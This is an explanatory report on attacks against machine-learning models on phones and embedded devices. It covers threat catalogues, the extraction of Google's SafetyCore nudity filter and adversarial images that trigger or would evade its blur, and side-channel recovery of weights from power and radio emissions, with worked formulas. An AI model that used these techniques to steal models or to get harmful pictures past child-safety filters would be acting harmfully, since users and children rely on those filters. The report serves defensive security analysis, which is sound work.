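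### Whether the lists include the model

Arm's *Platform Threat Model and Security Goals* (2020) sets out the reasoning behind PSA Certified. The main assets it lists are firmware, system data such as access policies and logs, and user data such as biometrics and credit card details. Keys and debug ports are secondary assets, which matter because an attacker can use them to reach the main ones. The list covers the door camera's face templates, as biometrics, but not the model that produces them.

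Arm also excludes threats to the operating system and applications, which is where most models are. The 2024 guide to attack methods has the same boundary. Its evaluators assume an attacker can already run code in the ordinary part of the device, outside the root of trust, and give no points for the effort of getting there. PSA doesn't require programs in that part to be isolated from each other, so an attacker may be able to read a model there before the scoring begins.

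A certificate can therefore show a camera maker how well the chip guards the model's decryption key, but it doesn't cover the weights once the camera has decrypted them. The scheme is meant to certify a foundation that many products can share, so this gap isn't a fault in it. But a maker would be wrong to count the certificate as a defence against model theft.

MITRE's EMB3D has a wider scope, and engineers apply it in three steps. They mark which properties on a list their device has, look up the threats attached to each, and then look up the mitigations for the threats that matter. For a device with a microprocessor, EMB3D lists power analysis, electromagnetic analysis, timing-related side channels and fault injection. It lists three more threats for a device with a hardware access port, including firmware extraction.

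Hahn and colleagues also grade how well established each threat is, using four levels that run from attacks observed in use, through known weaknesses and laboratory demonstrations, to theory. The door camera's table has no such column and would benefit from one. A burglar with a photograph and a laboratory with an electromagnetic probe are both real threats, but the strength of the evidence that anyone would use these methods against a door camera differs greatly between the two.

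MITRE's *EMB3D Threats Enumeration* lists 81 threats. None of their names refers to machine learning, and no EMB3D property describes a trained model or an accelerator. According to MITRE's *Version History*, the current version, 2.0.2 of June 2026, did not change the threats or properties. The last additions to them, in April 2025, concerned device logs.

Many of the general entries still apply to a model. MITRE's *TID-108* covers reading or altering the contents of storage chips, which is how an attacker would copy or replace a model file. *TID-115* covers extracting firmware through a debug port, and mentions that an attacker might find proprietary information as well as keys and passwords. Nine of the eleven rows in the door camera's table have a fairly close counterpart in EMB3D.

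The two attacks without a catalogue entry are blocking updates and holding a resident's picture up to the camera's lens. The picture attack is the more important omission. The person holding the picture doesn't break into anything, and the camera's hardware and software work as designed. The same is true of an attacker who trains a copy of the model on the camera's outputs, or who poisoned the training data a year before the camera left the factory. A catalogue organised by hardware and software properties has no obvious place for these attacks, because the weakness is in what the model has learned.

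EMB3D, in turn, includes a threat that the door camera's table lacks. In a rollback attack, the attacker installs older firmware to bring back a flaw that the maker has since fixed. The table's main defence for updates, checking the maker's signature, wouldn't stop this because the maker signed the old version too. The camera would also have to refuse any version older than the one it is running.

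Engineers could fill EMB3D's gap by adding a property such as "device includes a trained model" and attaching the four model attacks from the TinyML survey: deceptive inputs, functional extraction, backdoors and model inversion. MITRE accepts additions from the public. But the survey has little evidence on some of these attacks. For functional extraction, Huckelberry and colleagues found only one study on such small devices, in which the copied models reached 90% and 69% accuracy on two tasks.

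They suggest that small models may be easier to copy, because there are fewer possible designs and developers often start from the same few public ones. But the attacker has to feed chosen data into the device in place of its sensor's readings, which is harder than querying an online service, and the device may encrypt its outputs before sending them. They present all this as speculation, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

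Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have the most detailed list of AI assets, with eight types:

- inputs
- outputs
- details about outputs, such as confidence scores
- datasets
- model parameters, which include the weights
- the criteria for testing or monitoring a model
- the results of that testing or monitoring
- hyperparameters, which are settings for the model's design, data and training

At least two of these suggest rows missing from the door camera's table. If the camera reports how close a face came to matching, an attacker can use the score to improve a printed pattern step by step. A burglar could also use a report from the maker's tests, which is not stored on the camera, to see which faces the model confuses and start with those.

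### Attacks that need several steps

Hahn and colleagues deliberately limit EMB3D to single threats. In their example, an attacker takes a device apart to find an authentication key, then uses the key to get into a device remotely. EMB3D treats this as two threats. The door camera's table does the same with the encrypted model file and its key.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues record what an attacker gains from each weakness, using nine capabilities. Four involve reading an asset. The attacker can read all of it, read part of it, read it indirectly through a side effect, or see only when and how often the device uses it. Another four involve writing. The attacker can change anything in the asset, make limited changes, influence it indirectly, or add to it without being able to read the rest. The ninth is withholding the asset from its users.

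The analysis then has two halves. In one, the engineers go through the product and list every capability that some weakness could provide, which the paper calls the adversary's footprint. In the other, they describe each known attack by the least it requires. The second list doesn't depend on the product, so a company can reuse it. An attack with the requirements *R* is possible if this holds:

For every pair (*asset*, *capability*) in *R*, the footprint contains the same asset with that capability or one that implies it.

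To plant and use a backdoor through training data, an attacker must be able to add to that data and later make limited changes to the model's inputs. In the paper's example, the attacker wants to get extremist advertisements past an image filter. They add a faint pattern to some harmless training images, then put the same pattern on the advertisements they submit. The first step creates the backdoor and the second uses it, so the engineers need to prevent only one and can choose whichever is cheaper to prevent.

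Applied to the door camera, the method finds three routes to the weights:

| Route | Steps | Closest proximity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stored file | Copy the encrypted file (opened) and read the key (chip level) | Chip level |
| Working memory | Read the decrypted weights (opened) | Opened |
| Debug port | Read memory while the camera runs (opened) | Opened |

A route is as hard as its hardest step, and the theft is as hard as the easiest route:

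Proximity needed = min[max(*opened*, *chip level*), *opened*, *opened*] = *opened*

A better key store would therefore not make the weights any harder to steal until the maker had secured both the debug port and the working memory. The flat table contains all the facts needed to see this, but it lists the key store in its own row, so a team working down the list could easily spend money on it first.

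The method needs some changes for a device that the attacker holds. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use the example of a company language model that runs on servers and answers questions from internal documents. They treat the weights of a deployed model as read-only, because running a model doesn't change them. Someone who has opened the door camera can write a different model to its flash storage, so the engineers have to add that capability. They also have to keep the proximity column, since the nine capabilities describe what an attacker can do but not how close the attacker has to get to the device.

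The rules about which capabilities imply others are also cautious. They treat an attacker who can make any change to an asset as able to read it too, which isn't true of a port that allows writing but not reading. Huckelberry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can do both could edit the existing weights to add a backdoor, while one who can only write might have to replace all the firmware blindly. They leave it to engineers to rule out implied capabilities that don't apply.

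A footprint can also combine capabilities that no single person has. The supplier who could plant a backdoor by poisoning the door camera's training photographs is probably not the burglar at the door, and the backdoor is a threat only if the two cooperate or the trigger becomes known. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis for adversaries with different levels of access, which solves this problem but takes more work.

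Their method does cover parts from other companies. A maker that downloads a pretrained model can't inspect its training, so the maker writes down what an attacker might have done to the model before the download and why it believes the risk is limited. Acceptable reasons include the supplier's reputation, wide use of the model, and records of where it came from. Reputation alone is weak evidence, but writing the assumption down lets colleagues challenge it.

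ThreatFinderAI, a research tool from 2024, likewise starts from a system's AI assets and guides its users from those to threats and countermeasures.

### What researchers attack and what they defend

Catalogues depend on the research behind them, which is uneven. Huckelberry and colleagues counted about 347 publications on TinyML models, hardware and software between 2015 and 2023, and 9 on TinyML security. Many of the security papers were about using small models to protect other systems.

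The 2026 review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues covers a wider group of devices, including phones. They searched an academic database for papers from 2019 to 2025 on attacking or defending models that run on a device. Of 260 distinct results, they kept 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences. (Their introduction gives the total as 71, but their selection table shows 61.) They sorted the attack papers into six categories by main technique, so they put a paper about extracting a model and then using it to compute deceptive inputs under intellectual property attacks.

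| Category | What the attacker does | Attack papers |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Exploits leakage from the hardware | 2 |
| Intellectual property | Steals or reconstructs the model | 4 |
| Adversarial | Makes the model misclassify an input | 6 |
| Data privacy | Recovers information about training or input data | 2 |
| Integrity | Alters the model or the steps around it | 2 |
| Availability | Drains the battery or blocks the service | 1 |

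About a quarter of the attack papers concern model theft, compared with half of the defence papers. Adversarial attacks make up about a third of the attack papers, but the review assigns no defence papers to them. Its five groups of defences show a similar emphasis. Two improve trusted execution environments (TEEs), and a third group splits the model, usually so that the sensitive part can run inside a TEE. The other two are access control and obfuscation.

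Part of this imbalance probably comes from how the researchers searched. Their query for defence papers included the general word "defence", but its more specific terms, such as "trusted execution", "obfuscation" and "differential privacy", mostly concern secrecy, and none concern robustness to deceptive inputs. They also kept only papers about the stage at which a device runs its model, which would exclude defences applied during training, such as adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers train the model on deceptive inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly. Huckelberry and colleagues recommend it for small devices because it adds no computation once the model is running.

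The imbalance is therefore probably smaller than the counts suggest, but it is unlikely to disappear. A camera maker can choose from dozens of published ways to hide its model's weights. It will find much less written about how to stop someone fooling its kind of device with a photograph held up to the lens, which the household using the camera would probably care about more.

The small number of physical attacks needs even more careful interpretation, because both papers in that category rely on timing measurements that an attacker could make in software, without opening the case. One attack observes a cache that programs on the device share, and the other uses records of how long a graphics processor spends on each operation. The 17 do not include the experiments that Huckelberry and colleagues describe, in which researchers recovered weights from the power use or radio emissions of microcontrollers.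 An engineer who took the review's counts as a measure of risk would conclude that hardly anyone attacks models with instruments on the circuit board.

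## SafetyCore: a phone's image filter extracted and altered

People can often copy a model from their own phone without using instruments or opening the case. A study of SafetyCore, a service that Google introduced for Android phones in November 2024, shows what a copied model can be used for. Apps can use SafetyCore to check whether a picture contains sensitive content such as nudity. Google Messages uses it to blur such pictures and show a warning. According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, the classification runs only on the phone and Google doesn't receive the results.

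Google leaves the warnings off for adults unless they turn them on. They are on by default for users aged 13 to 17, who can turn them off, and for children whose accounts a parent supervises, who can't. A user who sees a warning can still view or send the picture.

### Copying the model

In September 2025, three researchers at the French company Skyld AI published *Breaking SafetyCore*. They searched the files that SafetyCore had downloaded to a Google Pixel 6 running Android 15 and found the model, unencrypted and in a format common on phones. This was direct extraction, since the file contained both the architecture and the weights.

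The researchers couldn't use the file to design an attack straight away. Phone formats only run a model forwards, from a picture to an answer, while an attacker wants to know which changes to the picture would produce a different answer. The model was also quantised, and its format uses a zero point *z*, the integer that stands for a weight of zero, as well as a scale *s*. Anyone with both can recover the approximate weight from the stored integer *q*:

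*w* ≈ *s* × (*q* − *z*)

The phone needs the scales and zero points to run the model, so the model file includes them. The researchers converted the model with an existing research tool and saw no significant difference between the rebuilt version and the original.

The researchers also had to work out what the model's outputs meant. The model takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and returns four numbers. Some of these numbers rose above 0.5 for explicit pictures, but all stayed below it for harmless ones. The researchers concluded that the model scores several categories of content separately, and inferred from this how its developers had probably measured its errors during training.

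### Using the copy to fool the filter

Developers train a model by calculating how wrong its answers are, a quantity called the loss, and adjusting the weights to reduce it. An attacker with a copy can leave the weights alone and adjust the picture to increase the loss instead. For a model *f*, a picture *x* and its correct answer *y*, the attacker looks for a small change *δ* that does this:

Maximise loss(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with no pixel value changing by more than *ε*

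The limit *ε* keeps the change hard for a person to see. The researchers used a standard method that changes the picture in many small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss. After each step, the method trims the total change to keep it within the limit.

The researchers altered three harmless pictures in this way and sent them to an Android phone. Google Messages blurred all three and warned that they might be explicit, so the changes designed on the rebuilt copy also worked on the unmodified app.

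The more harmful attack is the reverse, in which an explicit picture arrives unblurred. The researchers wrote that the same method achieves this, but gave no example for ethical reasons. Their claim is probably correct, because attackers who have a model's weights can usually change its answers in either direction unless its developers trained it to resist. Avoiding the blur may be harder than triggering it, though. If SafetyCore flags a picture when any of the four scores passes 0.5, an attacker has to raise only one score to trigger the blur, but has to keep all four down to avoid it.

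Three pictures are also too few to give a success rate, and the researchers didn't report how many attempts failed. Their claim that an attacker could bypass the filter completely, whatever the picture, goes further than their evidence. They acknowledged that altered pictures may no longer get past the filter when Google releases a new version of the model.

The researchers altered pictures and left the model unchanged, but an attacker could also disable detection by changing the model's weights. Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON, an attack that rebuilds a phone's AI model in an editable form and rewrites selected weights, without retraining, so that the model gives wrong answers on chosen inputs. A changed model affects only the phones on which the attacker can install it, while an altered picture can work on phones the attacker has never touched.

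The researchers also tried to reconstruct typical training pictures from the model, but this failed, probably because the pictures in each category were too varied. This attempt therefore didn't expose the training data, even though the weights were no longer secret.

Google doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the study. Seven months earlier, a spokesperson quoted in The Hacker News' *Android SafetyCore* (2025) had said that users control SafetyCore and that it classifies content only when an app requests it. The spokesperson was addressing a different concern, that Google was scanning people's phones. Google's help page warns that the feature "isn't perfect" and may miss nudity, but occasional mistakes are a smaller problem than mistakes an attacker can cause on purpose.

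### The attack as rows in a threat table

| Step | Component | Adverse action | Proximity | Property lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the model file | Stored model | Read | In hand, on the attacker's own phone | Confidentiality |
| Rebuild the model and design an altered picture | None on the phone | None | None | None |
| Send the altered picture | Incoming picture | Alter | Remote | Integrity of the filter's answer |

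A threat table made with the eight-step method would have included the theft, which is a standard row for any stored model. It would also have included the altered picture if the engineers had listed incoming pictures as a component. But it could easily have omitted the connection between the two threats, because the attacker connects them on a separate computer, where there is no component to analyse.

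Both rows look minor when scored separately. Google might reasonably decide that keeping this model secret matters little, since few rivals would build a business on a stolen nudity filter. CVSS 3.1 scores the theft at 2.8 when the confidentiality requirement is set to low.

For the altered picture, suppose the attacker needs no privileges, the victim has to open a message, and the loss of integrity is low because the filter only gives a warning. An analyst who assumes that the model is secret would rate the attack as highly complex:

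Impact = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.620

Base score = 1.412 + 1.620 = 3.032, which rounds up to **3.1**

Both scores are in FIRST's "Low" range. Once attackers have the model, they can test pictures privately until one works, so the attack complexity changes from high to low. This changes the complexity constant from 0.44 to 0.77 and raises the score to 4.3, or "Medium". The theft does little harm by itself, but it makes the other attack easier.

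Even 4.3 is probably too low. After copying the model once, one person can alter any number of pictures for any phone running the same version. Having the model can also help an attacker more than a change in one rating suggests, as it did in the phone-app experiments that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed.

Google's bug bounty rules similarly separate the two steps. Google (2023) accepts reports of extracting a confidential model's exact weights, and lists reliable misclassification in a security control as a separate attack. SecurityWeek reports that a newer bounty programme for AI flaws also covers theft of model parameters. It isn't clear that SafetyCore qualifies under the 2023 rules, because Google shipped the model unencrypted and users can dismiss the warning.

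Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' method lists the capabilities each attack requires, which would help engineers see the connection between theft and evasion. But it classes each capability as either required or not, and an attacker can evade the filter without SafetyCore's own weights. They could train a substitute on the filter's outputs or find a similar public model. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that used public models to fool 38 of 53 Android apps whose developers had adapted existing models. The table should therefore record that the theft makes evasion easier, without implying that keeping the model secret would prevent it.

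### When the phone's user is the attacker

The phone's user, so far the victim of a stranger who sends a picture, may also want to get past the filter. Conventional threat tables tend to leave out this kind of attacker, just as the smart camera profile assumed that the camera's administrator wasn't hostile.

Users currently have little reason to attack SafetyCore, because adults can leave the warnings off and anyone who sees a warning can continue past it. That would change if the filter could block an image. Google's *ContentSafetyManager*, the documentation for an Android interface still in development, lists "blocked" as a possible result alongside "allowed" and "warning". Android Authority's *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes* (2026) describes test code that would add SafetyCore to the screen many apps use for choosing photos.

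Governments may also require phones to block nude images. The British government plans a law that would make companies such as Apple and Google stop children from taking, sharing or viewing such images on their phones and tablets, according to The Straits Times' *Britain to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids' devices* (2026). The government has not decided which devices the law would cover.

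Under such a law, a 15-year-old who wanted to send a picture would have the phone, the model, the picture and as much time as they liked. The proximity column would no longer separate likely attackers from unlikely ones, because every user has a phone. Few teenagers could design an altered picture themselves, but one skilled person could write a tool that does it for them.

Huang and colleagues consider attacks through a model's input less practical than attacks on the stored model, because users normally control what their own phones process. That assumption is reasonable for an app that identifies plants, but it doesn't hold for a message filter, which checks both pictures that strangers send to the user and pictures that the user wants to send.

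Engineers also need to list ways around the filter that involve no machine learning. For example, Android Authority points out that a user could avoid the check on the photo screen by sending the picture as a file. Someone looking for the easiest route would try that before altering any pixels.

### How common unprotected models are

Many Android apps, like SafetyCore, leave their models readable. Nayan and colleagues collected about 210,000 Android apps dating from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models in them, about 3,000 of them distinct. A scan of the app files recovered 33.83% of the distinct models without breaking any protection. Counting every copy, it recovered 48.81%, so the unprotected models tended to appear in more apps. Some were probably free public models that developers had no reason to hide. The share of readable models rose over the period even though more defences became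 available.

Encrypted models were harder to get. When Nayan and colleagues tried Sun and colleagues' memory-search tool on 10 of them, they recovered nothing complete and useful, often for mundane reasons. Some apps wouldn't run their model until the user had registered a phone number from a particular country, and banking apps required a local bank account. These obstacles make it hard to steal models from thousands of apps automatically, but a thief who wants one valuable model can open a bank account.

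Nayan and colleagues also checked how much of the published research they could reproduce. They gave two graduate students up to a week to make each project work.

| | Listed | Code available | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 25 | 10 | 8 |
| Defences | 25 | 18 | 16 |

They reproduced 2 of the 14 attacks that rely on intercepted data or side channels, and all 3 of the attacks that start by taking apart an app's files and have public code. One tool that infers a model's structure from memory traffic gave the published results but failed on models from real apps.

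The simplest way to steal a model from a phone app is also the most likely to succeed, and the researchers used it to get SafetyCore's model. Huang and colleagues caution that a readable model doesn't automatically make the whole system vulnerable, because an attacker may still have no way to deliver a deceptive input or install an altered model. But an attacker can deliver a deceptive input to SafetyCore just by sending a message.

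### What protection costs

Encrypting the file adds little delay and uses little energy. On a Pixel 6, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB file in 0.02 seconds. In their energy tests, encryption used about 3 joules, while two defences that give model thieves misleading answers used about 30. They suggest that developers leave models unprotected mainly because the available tools are tied to particular vendors or to TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework used by only a small share of the models they found.

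An attacker can still capture an encrypted model once the phone has decrypted it, so researchers have built stronger defences. Huang and colleagues give these results for four of them:

| Defence | Reported protection | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator disguises the structure and weights | Structural similarity to the original falls to 0.67 | About 20% more memory; the app grows by 3.2 to 59.8 MB |
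| DynaMO links operations so that they give correct information only together | Weight extraction falls from 98.76% to 52.52% | 28.1% more memory |
| MMGuard ties the model to one app | Stolen or altered models stop working | Start-up overhead of 50 to 69%; worked on 37 of 43 apps |
| THEMIS adds a hidden mark of ownership | The mark works in over 80% of cases | Accuracy falls by up to 12.76% if the developer lacks labelled data |

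None of these defences makes a classifier harder to fool once an attacker has a working copy. ModelObfuscator and DynaMO may delay the copying, but a disguised model still has to produce the original answers when it runs, and an attacker can study those. THEMIS could help a company prove in court that a competitor stole its model, but it would not protect a child who receives a picture that the filter should have blurred.

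Adversarial training addresses evasion more directly. *Breaking SafetyCore* notes that it often makes the model perform less well and rarely removes the problem completely.

### When a developer can let the model be copied

Some developers don't try to keep the model secret. WhatsApp's Scam Alert, an optional feature in limited testing, warns users about likely scam messages from people outside their contacts (Meta, 2026). Meta publishes the model's weights so that outside researchers can confirm that it looks only for scams.

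Meta protects the model's integrity instead. Before releasing a version, it sends a list of cryptographic fingerprints of the model's files to another company, Cloudflare. Cloudflare signs the list, and a public log records the signed copy. The app refuses to load a model if the signature, the log entry or any of the fingerprints doesn't match. An attacker would have to defeat these checks to put an altered model on another person's phone.

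A scammer can still test messages against the published model until one gets through. Small, calculated changes are harder to make in text than in pictures, because a word can't change by a tiny fraction, but a scammer can rephrase the message. Meta can send out a new model without making users update the app, and it plans to reward researchers who find systematic ways to evade the model.

Model updates work best against deceptive messages and pictures already circulating, which may fail on the new model. They are less effective against a determined attacker, who can copy each version the day it is released and repeat the attack.

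A check on a server is stronger, because the attacker can't copy the server's model from a phone. A bank, for example, could compare a customer's face again on its own servers before releasing a large payment. SafetyCore and Scam Alert can't add a server check without breaking their developers' promise to keep message content on the phone during classification.

Accepting that people will copy a model is reasonable if the model is cheap or already public, and if a wrong answer does little harm or something else is likely to catch it. SafetyCore meets these conditions fairly well when an adult turns it on, because a picture that gets past the filter leaves them no worse off than they would be without it.

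It is a poor fit if a law makes the model the main protection children have from harmful pictures. Encrypting the file would then be worth the fraction of a second it takes. Google should still assume that somebody will obtain the weights, and should test the filter against attackers who have them.

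## Reading a model from its power use and radio emissions

The researchers who copied SafetyCore's model found it in a readable file. A developer can prevent this by encrypting the file, disabling the debug port and keeping the decrypted weights inside the chip. But the chip still has to multiply by those weights, and the electricity each multiplication uses depends on the numbers being multiplied. An attacker who measures that electricity can work out the weights without reading any memory.

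### Why the numbers affect the power

A digital chip represents each bit of a number as a high or low voltage on a wire. Raising a wire's voltage takes current, and a changing current creates an electromagnetic field around the chip. On many microcontrollers, the wires that carry data return to zero before each instruction, so loading a number raises one wire for each 1 in its binary form. Loading 15 (1111) therefore takes slightly more power than loading 8 (1000). Engineers call the number of 1s the Hamming weight. On larger chips, a register often keeps its old value until a new one replaces it, so the number of bits that change, called the Hamming distance, predicts power use better.

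These differences are tiny, and the chip's other activity mostly hides them, so the attacker needs many measurements to recover a weight. They guess the weight, predict how the power should vary from one input to the next, and compare the prediction with the measurements.

Suppose a chip multiplies a known input by a secret weight that is either 3 or 5. The attacker tries four inputs and counts the 1s in each binary product for both possible weights. The power readings are invented and in arbitrary units.

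| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | 1s | Product if the weight is 5 | 1s | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (11) | 2 | 5 (101) | 2 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 9 (1001) | 2 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 27 (11011) | 4 | 45 (101101) | 4 | 6.9 |
| 13 | 39 (100111) | 4 | 65 (1000001) | 2 | 7.4 |

The correlation coefficient *r* measures how well the predicted counts *p* follow the measured power *t*. It is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for no relationship:

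*r* = Σ(*p* − mean *p*)(*t* − mean *t*) / √[Σ(*p* − mean *p*)² × Σ(*t* − mean *t*)²]

If the weight is 3: *r* = 4.6 / √(4 × 5.54) = **0.98**

If the weight is 5: *r* = −1.0 / √(4 × 5.54) = **−0.21**

The attacker concludes from inputs 3 and 13 that the weight is 3. Inputs 1 and 9 can't separate the guesses, because both guesses predict the same number of 1s for each input.

Real signals are much noisier, and the right guess may reach a correlation of only 0.1. After *N* measurements, an unrelated guess typically produces a correlation of about 1/√*N* by chance, which is 0.1 for 100 measurements and 0.01 for 10,000. Taking more measurements makes a weak correlation stand out. Attackers usually need more measurements than this formula suggests, because many wrong guesses are close to the right weight and predict similar power use.

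Some wrong guesses predict exactly the same power as the correct one. A weight of 6 gives the same counts as a weight of 3, since doubling a binary number only shifts its digits. An attacker can tell the two apart by testing both against another value the chip computes, such as a running total that includes a weight they already know.

The method is powerful because it works on one weight at a time. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, so an attacker only has to test 256 million guesses for a model with a million weights, instead of 256 to the power of a million possible combinations.

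### From microcontrollers to Google's Edge TPU

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019), in *CSI NN*, assumed that the attacker had legally acquired a device with read-protected memory and could feed it inputs and measure its emissions. The researchers ran small networks on an 8-bit AVR microcontroller and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3, opened the chip packages, and held a probe over the chips.

Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies an activation function. These steps leave different patterns in the signal, so the neurons could be counted by eye. The time taken by the activation function showed which one it was. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU, the simplest, took about 6 microseconds on average, while softmax took 814.

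The researchers then used correlation to recover the weights of the first layer. Knowing those, they could calculate the inputs to the second layer and attack it in the same way. They tested copies of three networks from the Cortex-M3:

| What the network classified | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Power measurements of an encryption device | 60.9% | 60.87% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.16% | 98.15% |
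| Small colour photographs | 78.47% | 78.11% |

For the photograph network, the attack needed about 10,000 measurements per weight when it targeted a product stored in 8 bits (correlation about 0.34), and about 50,000 when it targeted a longer intermediate value (correlation about 0.1). A network still works with slightly wrong weights, unlike a cryptographic key, which is useless if one bit is wrong. In one test, the attack returned 0.890625 instead of 0.89.

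These networks are small, and no known side-channel attack has recovered a realistic model in full from an edge device.

An accelerator is harder to attack than a microcontroller because it performs many multiplications at once, so each weight contributes less to the signal. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU, a low-power accelerator, on a development board. They recovered the type of each layer and its settings, such as its number of nodes or the size of its filters, but didn't try to recover the weights.

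The attacker runs each of 5,530 possible layers on the board, records its emissions, and picks the layer whose emissions best match the target's, then repeats this for the next layer. Across 18 vision models, the researchers got 99.91% of the settings right on average and made no errors in 14 of the models. A typical mistake was to read a layer of 965 nodes as one of 963. Each layer took about three hours, so the largest model, with 242 layers, would take about a month.

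The attacker has to be able to run their own models on the device. A development board allows this, but a door camera that accepts only signed software doesn't. To attack the camera, they would have to buy a board with the same chip and hope that its emissions were similar enough to the camera's.

The accuracy figure also leaves out part of the architecture. In 17 of the 18 models, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers. Kurian and colleagues could sometimes identify those earlier layers, but only by setting weights in the target model to zero. For the accuracy tests, they assumed that the attacker would guess the connections correctly. They reported the vulnerability to Google.

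Other researchers have recovered weights from edge GPUs, graphics processors that also run neural networks. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) recovered weights from real-world image networks. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked the units that an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano uses for fast matrix multiplication.

These units multiply the same weight by 16 inputs at once. The earlier attack predicted the power for one of many parallel calculations and treated the rest as noise, while the newer one predicts the total for all 16. The newer attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. *Kraken* gives the average number of measurements as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. The earlier attack needed millions. Combining data from three moments when the chip used the same weight reduced the number to just over 10,000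 in one case.

But the researchers had to set most of the inputs to zero, so that each result depended on a single weight. An attacker can easily set inputs to zero only in the first layer, because later layers receive their inputs from the layers before them, so recovering a whole model this way remains difficult.

### A defence for a chip that is already on sale

The two standard defences, masking and shuffling, come from cryptography. Masking combines each secret value with a new random number before the chip uses it and removes the random number's effect at the end, so the power use in any one run no longer follows the weight. Shuffling changes the order of the multiplications. If a layer performs 200 of them in random order, the chip uses a given weight at a given moment in only one run out of 200 on average. Batina and colleagues recommended both defences in 2019, along with activation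 functions that always take the same time, but warned that they could slow the device considerably.

Neither shuffling nor masking suits the Edge TPU. The chip does many multiplications in parallel, so there is no sequence to shuffle, and its hardware doesn't offer the operations that masking needs. Google could add those operations to a future chip, but not to the ones it has already sold.

*No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025, since revised) proposes a defence that changes only the model's training. Three of its four authors also worked on the attack in *TPUXtract*. The paper assumes an attacker who has the device, chooses its inputs, measures its power use or emissions, already knows the layer settings, and wants the weights. It excludes fault injection and attacks that recover data from the chip's memory. The defender is the model's developer, who can't change the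 hardware or firmware.

The developer trains several versions of each layer, and the device picks one version of each at random every time it runs. Ten layers with three versions each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible networks. Each small batch of training examples updates only one randomly chosen version of each layer, so each version learns to work with any version of its neighbours. A penalty for similarity stops the versions from settling on the same weights.

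The Edge TPU can't follow an instruction such as "if the number is 2, use version *Y*", so the researchers made the selection with arithmetic. To select *Y* from versions *X*, *Y* and *Z*, the device multiplies them by 0, 1 and 0:

(*X* × 0) + (*Y* × 1) + (*Z* × 0) = *Y*

This doesn't work for convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights across an image, because Google's compiler requires their weights to be fixed in advance. For these layers, the chip instead runs every version in random order and keeps one result, which makes the defence slower.

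#### How much leakage remains

The researchers used a standard leakage test that compares runs on one fixed input with runs on random inputs. If the average signals differ by more than chance would explain, the device is leaking:

*t* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁²/*N*₁ + *σ*₂²/*N*₂)

Here *μ* is the average signal, *σ*² its variance and *N* the number of measurements, for fixed inputs (1) and random inputs (2). A score above 4.5 in either direction counts as a leak. Switching between versions barely changes the averages but makes the signal vary more, which lowers the score. The researchers derived an approximate upper limit for *V* versions:

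*t* ≤ *K* / √[*A* × *d*² × (*V* − 1)/*V* + *B*]

*K*, *A* and *B* depend on the chip and the measurements, and *d* is the distance between the two most similar versions. The formula suggests that making the versions more different is better than adding more of them. Going from two versions to eight raises (*V* − 1)/*V* from 0.5 to 0.875, which lowers the limit by at most 24% if *d* stays the same. In the experiments, *d* shrank as the researchers added versions, which cancelled some of that reduction.

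| Network | Versions | Reduction in peak leakage score | Accuracy change (percentage points) | Running time | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recogniser, both layers protected | 2 | First layer 1.9%; second 67.6% | +0.6 | 3.43× | 2.29× |
| Small photograph classifier, all layers protected | 2 | First layer 10.1%; others 48.3 to 92.6% | −0.5 | 2.58× | 2.06× |
| EfficientNet, a larger image classifier, first two layers protected | 3 | First layer 71.4%; second 48.8% | −0.3 | 3.17× | 1.04× |

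Accuracy fell by no more than 1.3 percentage points in any configuration in the paper's table of overheads. The loss of speed is more serious. With only two layers protected, EfficientNet's time per image rose from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds, which cut its rate from about 51 images a second to 16. That rate could be enough for a door camera but might not be for a car. In training, each pass through the data took 30 times as long with eight versions of the digit recogniser.

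The protection helps, but only to a limited extent. In the digit recogniser's second layer, the peak score fell from 312 to 101, still far above 4.5. The score grows with the square root of the number of measurements, so an attacker could bring it back to 312 by taking about 9.5 times as many. That could turn two days of measuring into nearly three weeks, which might deter a repairer but probably not a competitor.

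The researchers also tested a stronger configuration, with eight versions trained to be as different as possible. Most of the second layer's signal then scored below 4.5, although its peak was still slightly above. They took only 20,000 measurements here, compared with 100,000 in the earlier test on the same network. Five times as many measurements would multiply any real leak's score by about 2.2, so a score of 4 would become about 9. The test therefore doesn't show that the weights are safe from an attacker who takes more measurements. It also detects leakage but doesn't estimate how many measurements an attacker would need to recover a weight.

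#### The user's data

In the digit recogniser, the first layer's score barely changed because that layer processes the input directly and the defence protects only the weights. In *On Implementation-level Security of Edge-based Machine Learning Models*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues list input recovery as a separate aim of side-channel attacks, alongside copying the exact model and building a substitute. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues describe an electromagnetic attack that recovers inputs from the same Edge TPU.

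Input recovery is only useful to an attacker who can measure the device while it processes someone else's data. The hostile operator of a face recognition terminal could take measurements as it processes each customer's face. A burglar who steals a door camera can't do the same to the owner's visitors, because the camera no longer records them.

### Reading the layers from across a room

All these attacks require a probe close to the chip. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead used an antenna that fits in a backpack for their system, ModelSpy. Their paper, *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, won a Distinguished Paper Award at the NDSS security conference, according to Popular Science.

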